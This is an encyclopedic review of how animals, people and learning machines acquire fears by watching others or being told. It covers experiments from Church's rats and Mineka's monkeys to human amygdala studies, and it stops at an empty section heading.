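# Learning danger from others: observed and instructed fear in animals, people and machines

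## What it means to learn a danger without being hurt

Observational and instructed fear learning are two ways of learning to fear something without first being hurt by it. In observational fear learning, an observer watches another individual, the demonstrator, get hurt or show fear. In instructed fear learning, someone tells the learner that the thing is dangerous. Psychologists have run experiments on observed fear since 1959, neuroscientists have since traced much of the brain circuitry, and engineers have more recently tried to give learning machines a similar ability.

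Being able to learn a danger without being hurt matters because a learner that relies on trial and error must survive each encounter, which some hazards do not allow. Suppose each contact with a hazard kills with probability 0.2, and a learner needs three contacts before it reliably keeps away. Its chance of surviving all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so about 49 of every 100 learners on their own would die before they learned to avoid the hazard.

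Suppose the same hundred live in one group and, for simplicity, that watching a contact teaches as much as making one. Three contacts, whoever makes them, are then enough to teach everybody, and the expected toll is 3 × 0.2, or 0.6 deaths. If watching is only a third as good as doing, the group needs nine contacts and loses about two members. The group therefore still benefits even if watching teaches much less than doing. A fatal contact teaches a solitary learner nothing, but it may be the clearest lesson a bystander can get.

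Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues (2015), in *The ecology of human fear*, take a more general version of this arithmetic from the ecologists Lima and Dill. An animal's chance of dying to a predator over some period is

P = 1 − exp(−αdT)

where α is the rate at which it meets predators, d is the chance that a meeting is fatal, and T is the time it spends at risk. With d at 0.2 and three meetings expected, P comes to about 45%, a little under the 49% above because the number of meetings now varies by luck and some animals have none. Cutting the expected meetings from three to one brings P down to 18%. Mobbs and colleagues count learning from others among the things that can lower α.

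Terranova, Yokose and colleagues (2023), in *Systems consolidation induces multiple memory engrams for a flexible recall strategy*, infer that evolution strongly favours learning from others because some direct experience can be deadly. They cite examples including zebrafish, cows, monkeys and people. This argument from usefulness is plausible, but their own experiments test something narrower.

Here, a catastrophe means harm so severe or irreversible that the one who suffers it cannot use the lesson. If it strikes one member of a group at a time, the others can still learn by watching. But they have no demonstrator to watch if the catastrophe is unprecedented, meaning that no one they could learn from has suffered one of its kind.

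### Fear conditioning and how to measure it

Most laboratory work on fear starts from fear conditioning, in which an animal learns to fear a neutral signal because something painful has followed it. The signal is the conditioned stimulus, or cue. The painful event is the unconditioned stimulus, which is aversive without any training. The learned response is whatever the animal then does when it meets the cue alone.

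*Akhirin Functions as an Innate Immune Barrier to Preserve Neurogenic Niche Homeostasis* (2026), a study of mouse brain development, includes a typical fear-conditioning procedure as a memory test. A mouse explores a chamber for three minutes. White noise then plays for 30 seconds, and the mouse gets a shock through the floor during the last two. It gets three pairings of noise and shock, a minute apart. The next day it returns to the same chamber for five minutes, with no noise or shock, and freezing indicates that it has learned to fear the chamber. Two hours later it enters a chamber with a different floor and smell and hears the noise without a shock. Freezing now indicates fear of the noise.

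A simple and very influential account of what changes over the pairings is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, named after two psychologists:

ΔV = k(λ − V)

V is how strongly the cue predicts harm, λ is the size of the harm that occurs, and k is a learning rate between 0 and 1 that depends on how noticeable the cue is and on the kind of harm. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the actual outcome and the one the animal expected. (With several cues present, the V in brackets is their sum.) If λ is 1 and k is 0.5, V rises from 0 to 0.5 after the first shock, then to 0.75 and 0.875 after the next two. The first shock teaches the most because it is the least expected. If the noise later comes without a shock, λ is 0, the error is negative and V falls. Mobbs and colleagues warn that rules of this kind predict poorly when circumstances change, and that they also deal poorly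 with novelty and with extinction, the fading of a learned fear once the cue stops predicting harm.

In rodents the usual measure of fear is freezing, which means stopping all movement except breathing. According to *Conditional and unconditional components of aversively motivated freezing, flight and darting*, researchers have relied on it more than on any other defensive response over the past four decades. Freezing is easy to score, and in the wild it makes an animal harder for predators to find, but it is an incomplete measure of fear. Keysers and Gazzola (2023), in *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents*, point out that rodents freeze particularly when they cannot escape, and that an observer with somewhere to hide may run there instead. A low freezing score in a chamber with an exit is therefore weak evidence that the animal was unafraid.

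In *Modeling fear‐conditioned bradycardia in humans*, Castegnetti, Tzovara and colleagues (2016) explain that human studies typically record bodily signals because people do not visibly freeze when a coloured square appears on a screen. These studies chiefly record the skin conductance response, a brief rise in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweating, though the researchers show that a slowing heart can also be used. Since people also sweat from surprise or excitement, experimenters compare responses to two cues, one sometimes followed by a shock and one never followed by a shock, and take the difference as the sign of learning.

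None of these measures is the feeling of fear. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, describes experiments in which threatening images, shown too briefly to be consciously seen, set off bodily responses in people who reported no fear even when pressed. Kredlow, Fenster and colleagues (2021), in *Prefrontal cortex, amygdala, and threat processing*, accordingly use "threat" for the measured responses and "fear" for the emotion. Much of the rodent literature doesn't separate the two, and "shows fear" there usually means only that a mouse froze.

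### Three routes to the same fear

A child can come to fear dogs because one bit her, because she saw one bite her brother, or because her father told her that the neighbour's dog bites. The psychologist Stanley Rachman proposed this division into direct experience, observation and instruction, and researchers still use it. *Watch and Learn*, a paper on threat learning in childhood and later, defines observation broadly enough to include cases where the individual being watched suffers something aversive and cases where it only shows fear and keeps away. The paper adds that most early learning about threats comes from other people's experience.

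Observation and instruction differ in what replaces the pain. *Learning via instructions about observations* describes the demonstrator's behaviour as a "social" unconditioned stimulus. A fearful or pained face follows the cue, as the shock did in the mouse's chamber, and the rest of the conditioning scheme need not change. Instruction fits the scheme less well because a sentence can link the cue to harm without a painful event for anyone, but it can still produce fear. *Do CS-US Pairings Actually Matter?* recounts experiments in which Field and colleagues told children about Makis, a huge monster with fangs for eating children. The children reported more fear of this previously unknown thing, responded to it physiologically and avoided it.

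*Enhanced social learning of threat in adults with autism* describes a typical experiment on how humans learn danger by observation. Participants watched a video of a man facing a screen that showed coloured squares one at a time, six in each of two colours. He received shocks with one colour and never with the other. The participants then saw the same squares while the experimenters recorded their responses. The participants were never shocked, so any difference in their responses to the two colours had to come from the video and from what the experimenters had told them.

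The experimenters told participants beforehand that they would go through the same experiment as the man they observed, and reminded them before the test that the same colour would go with shocks. Human observation in this design therefore includes a good deal of instruction. Mice get no such instructions, so comparisons between the two species have to allow for this.

People probably learn about threats mainly through others. Kredlow and colleagues say this happens more often than not, and give the example of germs, which children fear because adults talk about them and visibly avoid them. Because people can learn about threats without experiencing them, they can also acquire strong fears of events they only imagine. In the scheme of Mobbs and colleagues, personal encounters can override what a person has learned from others.

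### A passing reaction and a lasting memory

A mouse that sees and hears another mouse receive shocks will often freeze. Keysers and Gazzola call this emotional contagion, the passing of an emotional state from one animal to another. Contagion on its own does not show that the observer has learned anything about a cue. Recorded squeaks can trigger contagion, and so can the sound of a rat moving and then suddenly stopping.

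Observational fear learning requires more than a fearful reaction in the demonstrator's presence. The observer must come to fear a cue or a place without being harmed there itself, and go on fearing it after the demonstrator has gone. Charron, Talbot and Plamondon (2025), in *Exploring rodent prosociality*, distinguish conditioning studies by their test, which measures how the animal responds to the cue after its exposure to the demonstrator. Many disputes in the field are about this distinction, because an experiment can find a strong reaction during the exposure but little or no learned fear afterwards.

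Shi, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *A modified mouse model for observational fear learning*, measured freezing in the same mice while they watched another mouse being shocked and again the next day. Each observer moved freely around a box while a demonstrator, in a barred cup in the corner, received a two-second shock every ten seconds for four minutes. The 16 observers froze more than 16 controls, which had watched a mouse that received no shocks. The gap was about 1.2 standard deviations, going by the reported test statistics, but freezing on the first day could not show whether the mice would remember. When the observers went back into the box the next day, they still froze more than the controls, but the gap had shrunk to about 0.7 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant, and some of the mice showed no fear-like behaviour.

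Terranova and colleagues tested for memory over a longer period. Male mice watched from one chamber while a demonstrator received shocks in another. The researchers returned the observers to the same chamber either one day or 28 days later and found extra freezing at both times. They detected no extra freezing when an opaque partition hid the demonstrator's chamber, so the sight of that chamber had apparently become the cue. Observers put into an unfamiliar chamber after 28 days also showed no extra freezing. This control matters because a mouse that has been through something unpleasant may be jumpier everywhere.

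In human studies, the second coloured square serves the same purpose, since a person who is merely upset should respond to both colours. Some experiments also separate an early test from a late one. In *Endogenous opioids regulate social threat learning in humans*, participants watched a demonstrator twitch and blink at shocks. They then saw the coloured squares themselves, first immediately afterwards and again in a long-term test, and no shock followed a square in either test.

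The reaction and the memory are still connected. In Terranova and colleagues' study, observer mice that froze more while watching also froze more when they returned to the same chamber. The reaction may help to form the memory, or some mice may be more fearful on every occasion.

### The amygdala and the anterior cingulate cortex

The amygdala, one of two brain regions that come up in nearly all of this work, is a group of nuclei deep in the temporal lobe. Animals and people need it in order to learn and express conditioned fear, and its basolateral part (BLA) links cues with harm. Kredlow and colleagues describe patients with amygdala damage who could say which cue the shock had followed, but whose skin conductance response to that cue was impaired. A person can therefore know about a danger without showing the normal bodily reaction to it, which bears on what a verbal warning can achieve.

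The anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobe and contributes to the unpleasantness of pain. In *Pavlovian fear memory induced by activation in the anterior cingulate cortex*, Tang, Ko and colleagues (2005) stimulated it directly in mice. The mice froze and later feared both the place and a sound. When the experimenters silenced the region with a drug, foot shocks no longer produced either memory. Keysers and Gazzola report that some ACC neurons in rats respond both to the animal's own pain and to the sight of another rat receiving shocks. *Roles of mediodorsal thalamus in observational fear-related neural activity* (2025) lists the ACC, the basolateral amygdala (BLA) and the connection from the ACC to the BLA as critical for observational fear.

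### Trial and error in a machine

Reinforcement learning trains a machine agent by trial and error, using rewards and penalties for what it does. For example, a small wheeled robot might have to cross a landing, marked out in squares, from a doorway to its charging dock. The short route runs along the top of a staircase. The robot's state is the square it is on, and its actions are moves in the four compass directions. The designer sets a reward of −1 for each move, +20 for reaching the dock, and −100 for falling down the stairs. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing a move on each square, and training adjusts the policy so that the robot collects more reward.

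Many methods keep an estimate, for every square and every move, of the total reward that will follow. After each move, the estimate shifts by a fraction of the prediction error, much as V does in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. If all the estimates start at zero, the move over the edge has the same estimate as the other three when the robot first arrives beside the stairs. The −100 is in the designer's program from the start, but it affects the estimate only once the robot has fallen. With a fraction of 0.5, the estimate for that move then drops from 0 to −50, and the robot will rank it below the alternatives. The robot can therefore learn from one fall, provided it is undamaged and someone can carry it back to the doorway.

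The robot also risks falling because it has to explore, which means trying moves that do not currently look best in case they turn out better. A robot that never explored might find the long way round first and never discover a shorter route. A common method is to pick a move at random one time in ten. Each time the robot is beside the stairs, this gives it a one in forty chance of rolling over the edge, even if its estimates already rank that move as the worst. Over 100 visits, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%. A fall hardly matters in a simulator, but on a real landing the first fall may destroy the robot, and safe exploration has become a research problem in its own right.

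The robot can also apply the update rule to another robot's fall. Suppose an earlier robot left a demonstration, a recorded sequence of its situations and actions, that ends at the bottom of the stairs. Running the rule on that record takes the estimate to −50 without a new fall. This helps only if the record covers the squares the new robot will visit and the two robots are similar enough that what broke the first would also break the second.

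## First experiments with rats, people, blackbirds and monkeys, 1959–1993

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists thought people learned their fears from their own painful experiences. The idea came from Ivan Pavlov's work on conditioning. John Watson and Rosalie Rayner applied it to an infant in 1920, and O. H. Mowrer turned it into a formal theory of anxiety in 1939. The theory does not easily explain why people fear things that have never hurt them. It can account for some learning from others, if another's pain has come to signal one's own, and the first well-known experiment on the subject produced this kind of learning.

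### Another's pain as a warning

Church (1959), in *Emotional reactions of rats to the pain of others*, measured a rat's distress by how much it slowed down at a task. As Scientific American's *Do Animals Feel Empathy?* recounts, Church trained rats to press a lever for food, then shocked another rat in a neighbouring cage. Any slowing soon wore off. Church next gave some of the rats six one-second shocks, each after another rat had been shocked for 30 seconds. These rats then pressed far less whenever another rat was in pain. The effect weakened with time but was detectable after ten days.

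Rats in one control group never received a shock, and they did not slow down. Rats in the other received shocks unconnected with another rat's pain, and they slowed down less than rats whose shocks were paired with it. Shocks alone therefore had some effect, and the pairing increased it.

In fear conditioning terms, the other rat's pain was the cue and the rat's own shock was the unconditioned stimulus. This is nearly the reverse of observational fear learning, where another's pain replaces the shock. Church's experiment fits the old theory well. It did not settle whether a rat that had never been hurt could learn anything from another's pain, and researchers still dispute this.

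Pigeons behaved like Church's rats at first. In *An experimental analysis of "empathic" response*, every bird worked less at its trained task while a neighbour received shocks, and the effect also weakened with repetition.

Experiments with people came closer to showing learning without being hurt. In 1962 the psychologist Seymour Berger had observers watch a performer who jerked an arm after a buzzer sounded, apparently because of a shock. The observers' skin began to respond to the buzzer, although nobody shocked them. The performer was only acting, so the observers' belief in the shocks was enough to produce the response.

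It was less clear what the skin response measured. In earlier studies it had declined over the trials, as if observers were getting used to the other person's pain. In *Vicarious Instigation, Conditioning, and Frequency of Apparent Shock to the Performer*, Berger asked people to rate their feelings instead. Three groups of 14 watched someone apparently receive one, five or nine shocks, and those who saw more shocks felt worse. Berger suggested that the earlier decline occurred because the skin response adapted. The ratings were also evidence against the idea that an observer's distress is itself a conditioned response, learned from the observer's own painful experiences. A conditioned response should fade if no pain follows, but distress was greater in people who saw more shocks.

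In *Instigation and conditioning of vicarious affective responses* (1965), observers watched someone fail at a task and learned to respond to a warning signal with arousal, much as in Berger's experiment. But failure followed by a shock produced no more of this learning than failure alone. An observer's sweating palms may therefore reflect embarrassment or tension on the other person's behalf, without any fear of the shock.

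Learning from another person's pain also depends on the observer's own arousal. Bandura and Rosenthal (1966), in *Vicarious classical conditioning as a function of arousal level*, varied observers' arousal, partly with injections of epinephrine (adrenaline), and measured how strongly their skin responded to a signal that accompanied another person's apparent pain. Moderately aroused observers learned best, and very agitated ones did worse. One plausible reason is that highly distressed observers look away or try to think of something else.

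### Rachman's case for three pathways

In a 1977 critique, Stanley Rachman argued that conditioning alone could not explain human fears. Many people had lived through air raids without developing lasting fears, while many patients with phobias could recall no painful encounter with the thing they feared. Far more people also fear snakes than have been bitten by them. These facts led Rachman to propose the three pathways described earlier. The case for learning by observation rested partly on evidence that children's fear during air raids tended to resemble their mothers'.

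Similar fears in a mother and child do not show that the child learned by watching, because the two share genes and had been through the same raids. Later researchers often just asked people where their fears came from. According to *Do CS-US Pairings Actually Matter?*, several such studies identified observation and instruction as common sources of children's fears.

Withers (1994) studied 191 people in *The Relationship of Conditioning Experiences to Strength of Fear* and got a different result. Rachman had predicted that fears acquired directly would differ from others in strength and in the mix of bodily reactions and anxious thoughts. Withers found no difference in that mix, and most people attributed both their strong and their moderate fears to direct experience. They were also more certain of the cause when they did so. Withers suggested that direct experiences may be easier to remember.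 A child can usually name the day a dog bit them, but may have no single event to report after ten years of watching a nervous parent cross the road to avoid dogs.

Memory is therefore poor evidence of which pathway produced a fear, and telling the pathways apart takes an experiment that controls what the learner sees. *The Association Between Parent-to-Child Fear Learning Pathways and Anxiety Sensitivity* lists many such experiments that psychologists have since run with children. The children became more afraid of unfamiliar toys or animals after seeing a parent react to them with a fearful face. The animal experiments of the following years were even more tightly controlled.

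### Blackbirds that learned to attack a harmless bird

Many small birds mob owls and hawks, gathering round them, calling loudly and sometimes attacking. This is risky, and biologists have proposed at least ten explanations of what the birds gain. In *Cultural transmission of enemy recognition* (1978), the ethologist Eberhard Curio and two colleagues tested one of these explanations, that mobbing teaches other birds what to treat as an enemy.

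The experimenters put two captive European blackbirds in separate cages, with a box between them divided so that each bird could see only the compartment facing it. One bird, the demonstrator, saw a stuffed owl and began to mob it. The other, the observer, saw a stuffed honeyeater, a harmless Australian bird that it could not have met before. To the observer, the demonstrator seemed to be mobbing the honeyeater, and the observer joined in. When the experimenters later showed it the honeyeater alone, it mobbed again.

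Each observer then became the demonstrator for a new blackbird, and the response passed along a chain of at least six birds. The owl was needed only at the start, and the later birds had no evidence that the honeyeater was dangerous except another blackbird's behaviour.

*The Adaptive Significance of Avian Mobbing*, from the same research group, reported that taught birds mobbed the honeyeater about as strongly as they mobbed a genuine predator. Birds could also learn to mob a plastic bottle of similar size, but less strongly. Birds that had got used to the honeyeater beforehand still learned to mob it. Mobbing is as much an attack as a retreat, so it is hard to say how much of this response was fear. But the experiments do show that animals can pass on a defensive response to something that has never harmed any of them.

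### Monkeys and snakes

Researchers used rhesus monkeys to study a stronger and more familiar fear, the fear of snakes. A 1980 study by Mineka, Keir and Price compared ten monkeys reared in the wild with ten reared in a laboratory, according to its abstract, which is reproduced in PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes*. The experimenters put food on the far side of a real snake or a snake-like object. Most of the wild-reared monkeys were unwilling to reach for the food and became visibly disturbed, even when the snake was a toy. Most of the laboratory-reared monkeys reacted only mildly. The wild-reared monkeys had evidently learned something the others had not, but the comparison could not show whether they had learned it from snakes or from other monkeys.

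Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and their colleagues then let laboratory-reared monkeys watch wild-reared ones with snakes. Most of the observers did not fear snakes at first, but after several sessions most feared them intensely. Cook and Mineka (1989) summarise the experiments in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* and add that the fear was still there three months later. Selbing (2017), in *Learning From the Behaviors and Experiences of Others*, credits them and their colleagues with the term "observational conditioning" for this kind of learning.

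In the usual test, a treat lay on a ledge behind an open, transparent box, and the monkey had to reach over whatever was in the box to get it. The experimenters timed the reach, up to a limit of 60 seconds, and recorded twelve signs of disturbance, including clutching the cage, grimacing and retreating to the back wall. General nervousness alone would not explain why a monkey reached readily over a wooden block but would not reach over a toy snake.

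Monkeys learned quickly. In the studies that tested them repeatedly, their fear had typically reached its full level by the first test, after four sessions. In 1993 Mineka and Cook reported significant fear of snakes after a single session.

The amount of fear observers acquired correlated strongly with the amount their demonstrators showed. In the 1993 experiments, the demonstrator's fear had a similar correlation with the observer's distress while watching. These results fit the view that the demonstrator's fear acts as a "social" unconditioned stimulus, and that a stronger stimulus produces more learning.

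Another of the 1993 experiments separated the passing reaction from the learned fear. Some observers could see both the demonstrator and the snake that frightened it, and others could see only the demonstrator. All of them were distressed in the first session, but only those that could see the snake stayed distressed in later sessions. Mineka and Cook concluded that monkeys quickly get used to another monkey's fear, as Church's rats had got used to another rat's pain, and that the lasting distress was probably the observers' own new fear of snakes.

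### The same fear, with flowers in place of snakes

If a monkey can learn to fear snakes by watching another monkey, it might be able to learn to fear anything that way. This is hard to test with a live demonstrator, because monkeys are not afraid of flowers and so will not show fear of them. A weak display of fear would not be enough, because the strength of the demonstrator's fear affects how much the observer learns.

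Cook and Mineka solved the problem with video editing. They filmed two monkeys reacting in terror to a live snake and a very large toy one, then replaced the snake with either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers, so the fearful behaviour was identical in both versions. One of the monkeys was a 32-year-old female from the wild. The other was a laboratory-reared seven-year-old that had learned to fear snakes by watching.

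The observers were 22 laboratory-reared monkeys. One group saw the snake version and the other the flower version, and both also saw the filmed monkeys reach calmly over wooden blocks. Each observer had twelve sessions over three to four weeks. Each session had two tapes with six one-minute scenes of a frightened monkey on each, so each observer saw 144 minutes of these scenes in total.

Before the videos, both groups reached quickly over all the objects. Afterwards, the snake group hesitated over toy snakes and showed more disturbance, while the flower group still reached over flowers as readily as over blocks. A test of whether the groups' reaching times had changed differently gave a p-value of about 0.02, which is respectable evidence for so few animals. But the evidence is less tidy than the usual retelling suggests. The researchers also tested the monkeys in a second apparatus, and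 left out the details partly because some of those results fell just short of significance.

Their second experiment used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit with 20 other monkeys. This time every observer saw both toys. In one version the filmed monkeys panicked at the crocodile and were calm with the rabbit, and in the other they did the reverse. Observers of the first version came to fear the crocodile, but observers of the second came to fear neither toy.

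The second version is an important control because it shows that what the monkeys learned depended on which toy the fear accompanied. The monkeys that had watched panic at the rabbit did not recoil from the crocodile. They should have if seeing so much panic simply made monkeys jumpy enough to recoil from anything reptilian.

### Protection by a calm demonstrator

A demonstrator can also teach that something is safe. In a 1986 experiment, Mineka and Cook first let some laboratory-reared monkeys watch another monkey behave calmly around snakes, then showed them one that was afraid of them. Most of these monkeys did not become afraid of snakes. Monkeys that had only spent time near snakes, or had watched a monkey behave calmly around other objects, did acquire the fear. The researchers called the effect immunization.

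*Inhibition of vicariously learned fear in children using positive modeling* applied the idea to children aged seven to ten, who were shown pictures of unfamiliar animals paired with pictures of frightened faces. Beforehand, one group saw the animals with calm models, another got used to seeing the animals, and a third had no preparation. Both kinds of preparation reduced the fear that the children later learned from the frightened faces. Familiarity alone helped the children although it had not helped the monkeys, perhaps because a photograph of a frightened face teaches fear much less strongly than a panicking monkey does. Written information did not protect the children. The researchers suggest that protection works best when it comes through the same pathway as the fear.

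Watching a calm demonstrator can also reduce an existing fear. Selbing describes an experiment in which people first learned to fear a cue by receiving shocks themselves. Watching someone else encounter the cue safely then reduced their fear more than encountering it safely themselves.

This protection is useful when the fear would be groundless, but it works just as well against fear of a real danger. A young monkey that had seen its companions meet cobras unharmed would be slower to learn from one that was harmed. When a hazard is rare, individuals mostly see others come to no harm beforehand.

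### Evolved preparedness and its rivals

In 1971 the psychologist Martin Seligman had already offered an explanation for the difference between snakes and flowers. He proposed that natural selection has prepared people to learn certain fears quickly, because ancestors who did so were more likely to survive. This would explain why phobias of snakes, spiders and heights are much more common than phobias of hammers and electrical outlets.

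Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, developed the proposal into the idea of an evolved "fear module" centred on the amygdala. They describe the module as automatic, triggered by only some things, and hard to influence through conscious thought. They cite three studies, covering 206 patients in London, Sri Lanka and Scotland, in which raters judged how dangerous the objects of phobias would have been to people before modern technology. Most phobias scored four or five out of five. A fourth group of researchers used another method and reached somewhat different conclusions. Such ratings are weak evidence, because raters can easily think of an ancestral danger once they know what people fear.

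In Arne Öhman's more direct experiments on people, volunteers received shocks along with pictures of snakes and spiders or of flowers and mushrooms. After the shocks stopped, their skin responses to the snakes and spiders tended to last longer than those to the flowers and mushrooms. Other laboratories have not always reproduced this result. Adult volunteers have also heard about snakes all their lives, so the psychologist Graham Davey could argue that they expect something bad to follow a snake, which would explain the result without an inherited bias.

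The monkeys matter most here because they had grown up in a laboratory without snakes, crocodiles, flowers or rabbits and, unlike people, could not have learned about them from stories. Davey's explanation cannot easily account for their fear, though it may still account for a good deal of human fear.

The monkeys' difficulty with flowers was specific to linking them with fear. In a separate experiment in which the pictures signalled food, monkeys learned about the filmed flowers roughly as fast as about the snakes. The flowers were also more brightly coloured than the toy snakes, so dullness does not explain the difficulty.

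Other researchers have suggested that people fear animals that look slimy or move suddenly. Cook and Mineka see a problem with this suggestion, because a rubber snake on a screen neither looks slimy nor moves suddenly. They do not claim, however, that monkeys inherit a complete picture of a snake. An inherited sensitivity to long, curved shapes might be enough.

Ross Menzies and J. Christopher Clarke argue instead that some fears need no direct or indirect association with harm. These fears emerge as a child develops, given ordinary background experience. Infants, for example, seem to become afraid of heights only after a short period of moving about by themselves. The mild reactions of laboratory-reared monkeys to snakes are evidence against this view for fear of snakes, although its defenders could reply that a cage does not provide ordinary background experience.

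The evidence for a bias in what monkeys learn is stronger than the evidence for its origin, although the evidence from the two videotape experiments comes from only two pairs of toys. Rhesus monkeys evolved in India among cobras, so snakes were plausibly a threat to their ancestors. Cook and Mineka admit that there is even less evidence that crocodiles preyed on them, and that the monkeys may have treated the toy crocodile as a kind of snake. They propose testing primates that evolved without dangerous snakes, and testing monkeys with harmless reptiles such as turtles.

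Despite the bias, animals can also learn from one another to fear or avoid things that did not threaten their ancestors. Blackbirds learned to mob a bottle. In Mason and Reidinger's *Observational Learning of Food Aversions in Red-Winged Blackbirds (Agelaius phoeniceus)*, birds learned to avoid food marked by a colour after watching another bird eat it and fall ill. People in the experiments described earlier learned to fear coloured squares. Ohman and Mineka accept that arbitrary cues can come to produce fear, but say that the learning is harder or fades sooner.

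### Inherited and borrowed caution in a simulation

Preparedness and learning from others both spare an animal from having to learn about a danger by being harmed. If one works well, it is not obvious why evolution would keep the other. Lindström, Selbing and Olsson (2016) studied this question in *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments* by simulating a population of 100 agents over 50,000 time steps.

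At each step, every agent chooses one of ten options, which might stand for foods or places. Each option carries a reward between 0 and 20. Up to seven of the ten are also dangerous, and choosing a dangerous one kills the agent half the time. Survivors update their estimate of the option with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, using a learning rate of 0.3. The chance of choosing option i is

Pr(i) = exp(Qᵢ + Pᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Qⱼ + Pⱼ)

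where Q is what the agent has learned about an option and P is its inherited liking or dislike for it. P starts at zero and changes only by mutation. Survivors replace the dead with offspring, and agents that have collected more reward are more likely to reproduce.

Mutation can also give agents two ways of learning from others. One is to watch a randomly chosen agent at each step and learn from its outcome as if it were their own. The other is to receive a parent's estimates at birth.

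A death counts as an outcome of −1,000 for an agent that watches it. If the agent's estimate for an option starts at 10 and it sees another agent die from choosing that option, the estimate falls to 10 + 0.3 × (−1,000 − 10), or −293, and the agent will practically never choose it. Parents that learn only from their own experience have never had a fatal outcome, so they can teach their offspring which options are good but not which are deadly. Agents that both watch others and inherit estimates can also pass on what they learned from the deaths they saw.

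Agents with both abilities generally came to dominate when rewards changed over time. Preparedness evolved even in those populations. It sharply reduced agents' risk of death, but they collected less reward because they stuck to a few options and missed improvements elsewhere. Preparedness also weakened selection for learning from others, which had less to contribute. As the number of dangers grew, agents mainly evolved a stronger inherited liking for safe options, while inherited dislikes were about equally strong in safe and dangerous worlds.

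The results were different when the dangers could change, with a probability of 0.001 at each step. Agents that combined watching with parental learning clearly dominated, and preparedness contributed little. An inherited bias can only reflect dangers that lasted for many generations, whereas an observer can learn about a new danger from its first victim. However, the researchers could run this version with only one dangerous option at a time, because the populations died out when there were more.

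Lindström and colleagues call their treatment of social learning a best case, since watching has no drawbacks and agents never misread what they see. Their agents also differ from the monkeys in preparedness. The agents learn equally well from a death at any option, and their inherited bias affects only what they choose. Cook and Mineka's monkeys seemed to have a bias in the learning itself, so the same display of terror taught them to fear a snake but not a flower. A population with that kind of bias would do worse against new dangers than the simulated one, because its members could watch an unfamiliar danger harm a companion and still not learn to fear it.

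## Watching and being told in the human brain, 2001–2007

By 2001, neuroscientists knew a good deal about how the brain learns fear from painful shocks, but they did not know whether fear learned from other people uses the same circuit. Another person's grimace might activate that circuit in place of the shock, or fear learned from others might depend mostly on knowledge and reasoning instead. Lanzilotto, Dal Monte and colleagues note in *Learning to fear novel stimuli by observing others* that researchers have typically thought of direct and social fear learning as using separate networks.

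*Contributions of the Amygdala to Emotion Processing* (Phelps and LeDoux, 2005) describes the circuit for learning from pain in rats. Signals from a tone and from a shock meet on single cells in the lateral nucleus of the amygdala. The central nucleus then triggers freezing and changes in blood pressure and stress hormones.

Some of the human evidence came from patients with amygdala damage, who know that a cue predicts a shock but lack the normal skin response to the cue. Phelps and Banaji (2006), in *Animal Models of Human Attitudes*, describe one such patient, SP, whose amygdala was damaged on both sides. Her skin responded normally to mild shocks but never to the blue square that came with them. Patients with damage to the hippocampus, a neighbouring region important for conscious memory, have the skin response to the cue but cannot report what happened in the experiment.

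Instructed fear was therefore a good test of how much the two kinds of learning share. A person who has only been told that a square predicts a shock has the same knowledge as SP. If that knowledge can produce a bodily fear response without the amygdala, instructed fear must use different brain mechanisms from conditioned fear.

### A shock that never came

Phelps, O'Connor and colleagues (2001), in *Activation of the left amygdala to a cognitive representation of fear*, told volunteers that they might receive a shock while a blue square was on the screen. Another cue meant they were safe. Nobody received a shock. The researchers measured skin conductance and scanned the volunteers with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity.

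The left amygdala responded more to the threatening cue than to the safe one, and the strength of its response correlated with the skin response. Psychologists had known for decades that a verbal threat could make people sweat much as conditioning does. The scans showed that a verbal threat was also enough to engage the amygdala, a region known for its role in learning from pain. The insula, a region of cortex folded deep inside the brain, was also active. The researchers proposed that it passes the cortex's representation of the danger to the amygdala.

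Phelps and Banaji doubt that the amygdala contributes much while a person is listening to the warning, because a remark about a possible future shock is not very upsetting. They think it is more likely to contribute later, when the cue appears and the body reacts. The comparison between the two cues could not test whether the amygdala contributes during the warning, because it measured only what happened after people had heard the instructions.

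The later paper *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* found that instructions updated people's responses in those two regions but not in the amygdala, where responses depended on the shocks people received. So a warning may engage the amygdala when no experience contradicts it, but have less influence there once a person has been hurt.

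### Patients with surgery on one side

In *A double dissociation in the affective modulation of startle in humans*, Funayama, Grillon and colleagues (2001) tested whether instructed fear needs this part of the brain. Their patients had undergone a temporal lobectomy, which removes part of the temporal lobe on one side, usually to treat epilepsy.

The researchers measured startle instead of sweating. A sudden loud noise makes people blink, and they blink harder if they are already afraid or looking at something unpleasant. The researchers looked for this stronger blink first while people viewed unpleasant pictures and then while they saw a cue they had been told signalled a possible shock.

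| Group | Stronger blink during unpleasant pictures | Stronger blink under threat of shock |
|---|---|---|
| No surgery | Yes | Yes |
| Surgery on the left | Yes | No |
| Surgery on the right | No | Yes |

The patients with left-sided surgery blinked harder at unpleasant pictures, so their startle reflex and their response to unpleasant things were at least partly intact. This makes it less likely that they differed from the other patients simply because they had weak blinks or were hard to frighten. They also understood the warning. According to Phelps and Banaji, patients who showed no bodily sign of instructed fear could still say that the blue square meant a possible shock.

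Funayama and colleagues suggest that the left side matters for fears acquired through language because the left hemisphere generally handles verbal material. This fits the left amygdala activity in the scanning experiment. However, the operation removes more than the amygdala, and the researchers relied on additional case studies to argue that the amygdala was responsible.

The evidence is less consistent for pictures. Bowers, Gilmore and colleagues report in *Affect modulation of startle by verbal contextual stimuli* that, in their earlier study, surgery on the right also disrupted the stronger blink during unpleasant pictures, while surgery on the left did not. But *Anteromedial Temporal Lobe Damage Blocks Startle Modulation by Fear and Disgust* (2004) found impairments with damage on either side, in six patients each. With so few patients, either result could depend on exactly what tissue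 each person had lost. This disagreement does not affect the finding about verbal threats, but it is probably too simple to say that the left amygdala handles verbal threats and the right handles visual ones.

### Cues too brief to notice

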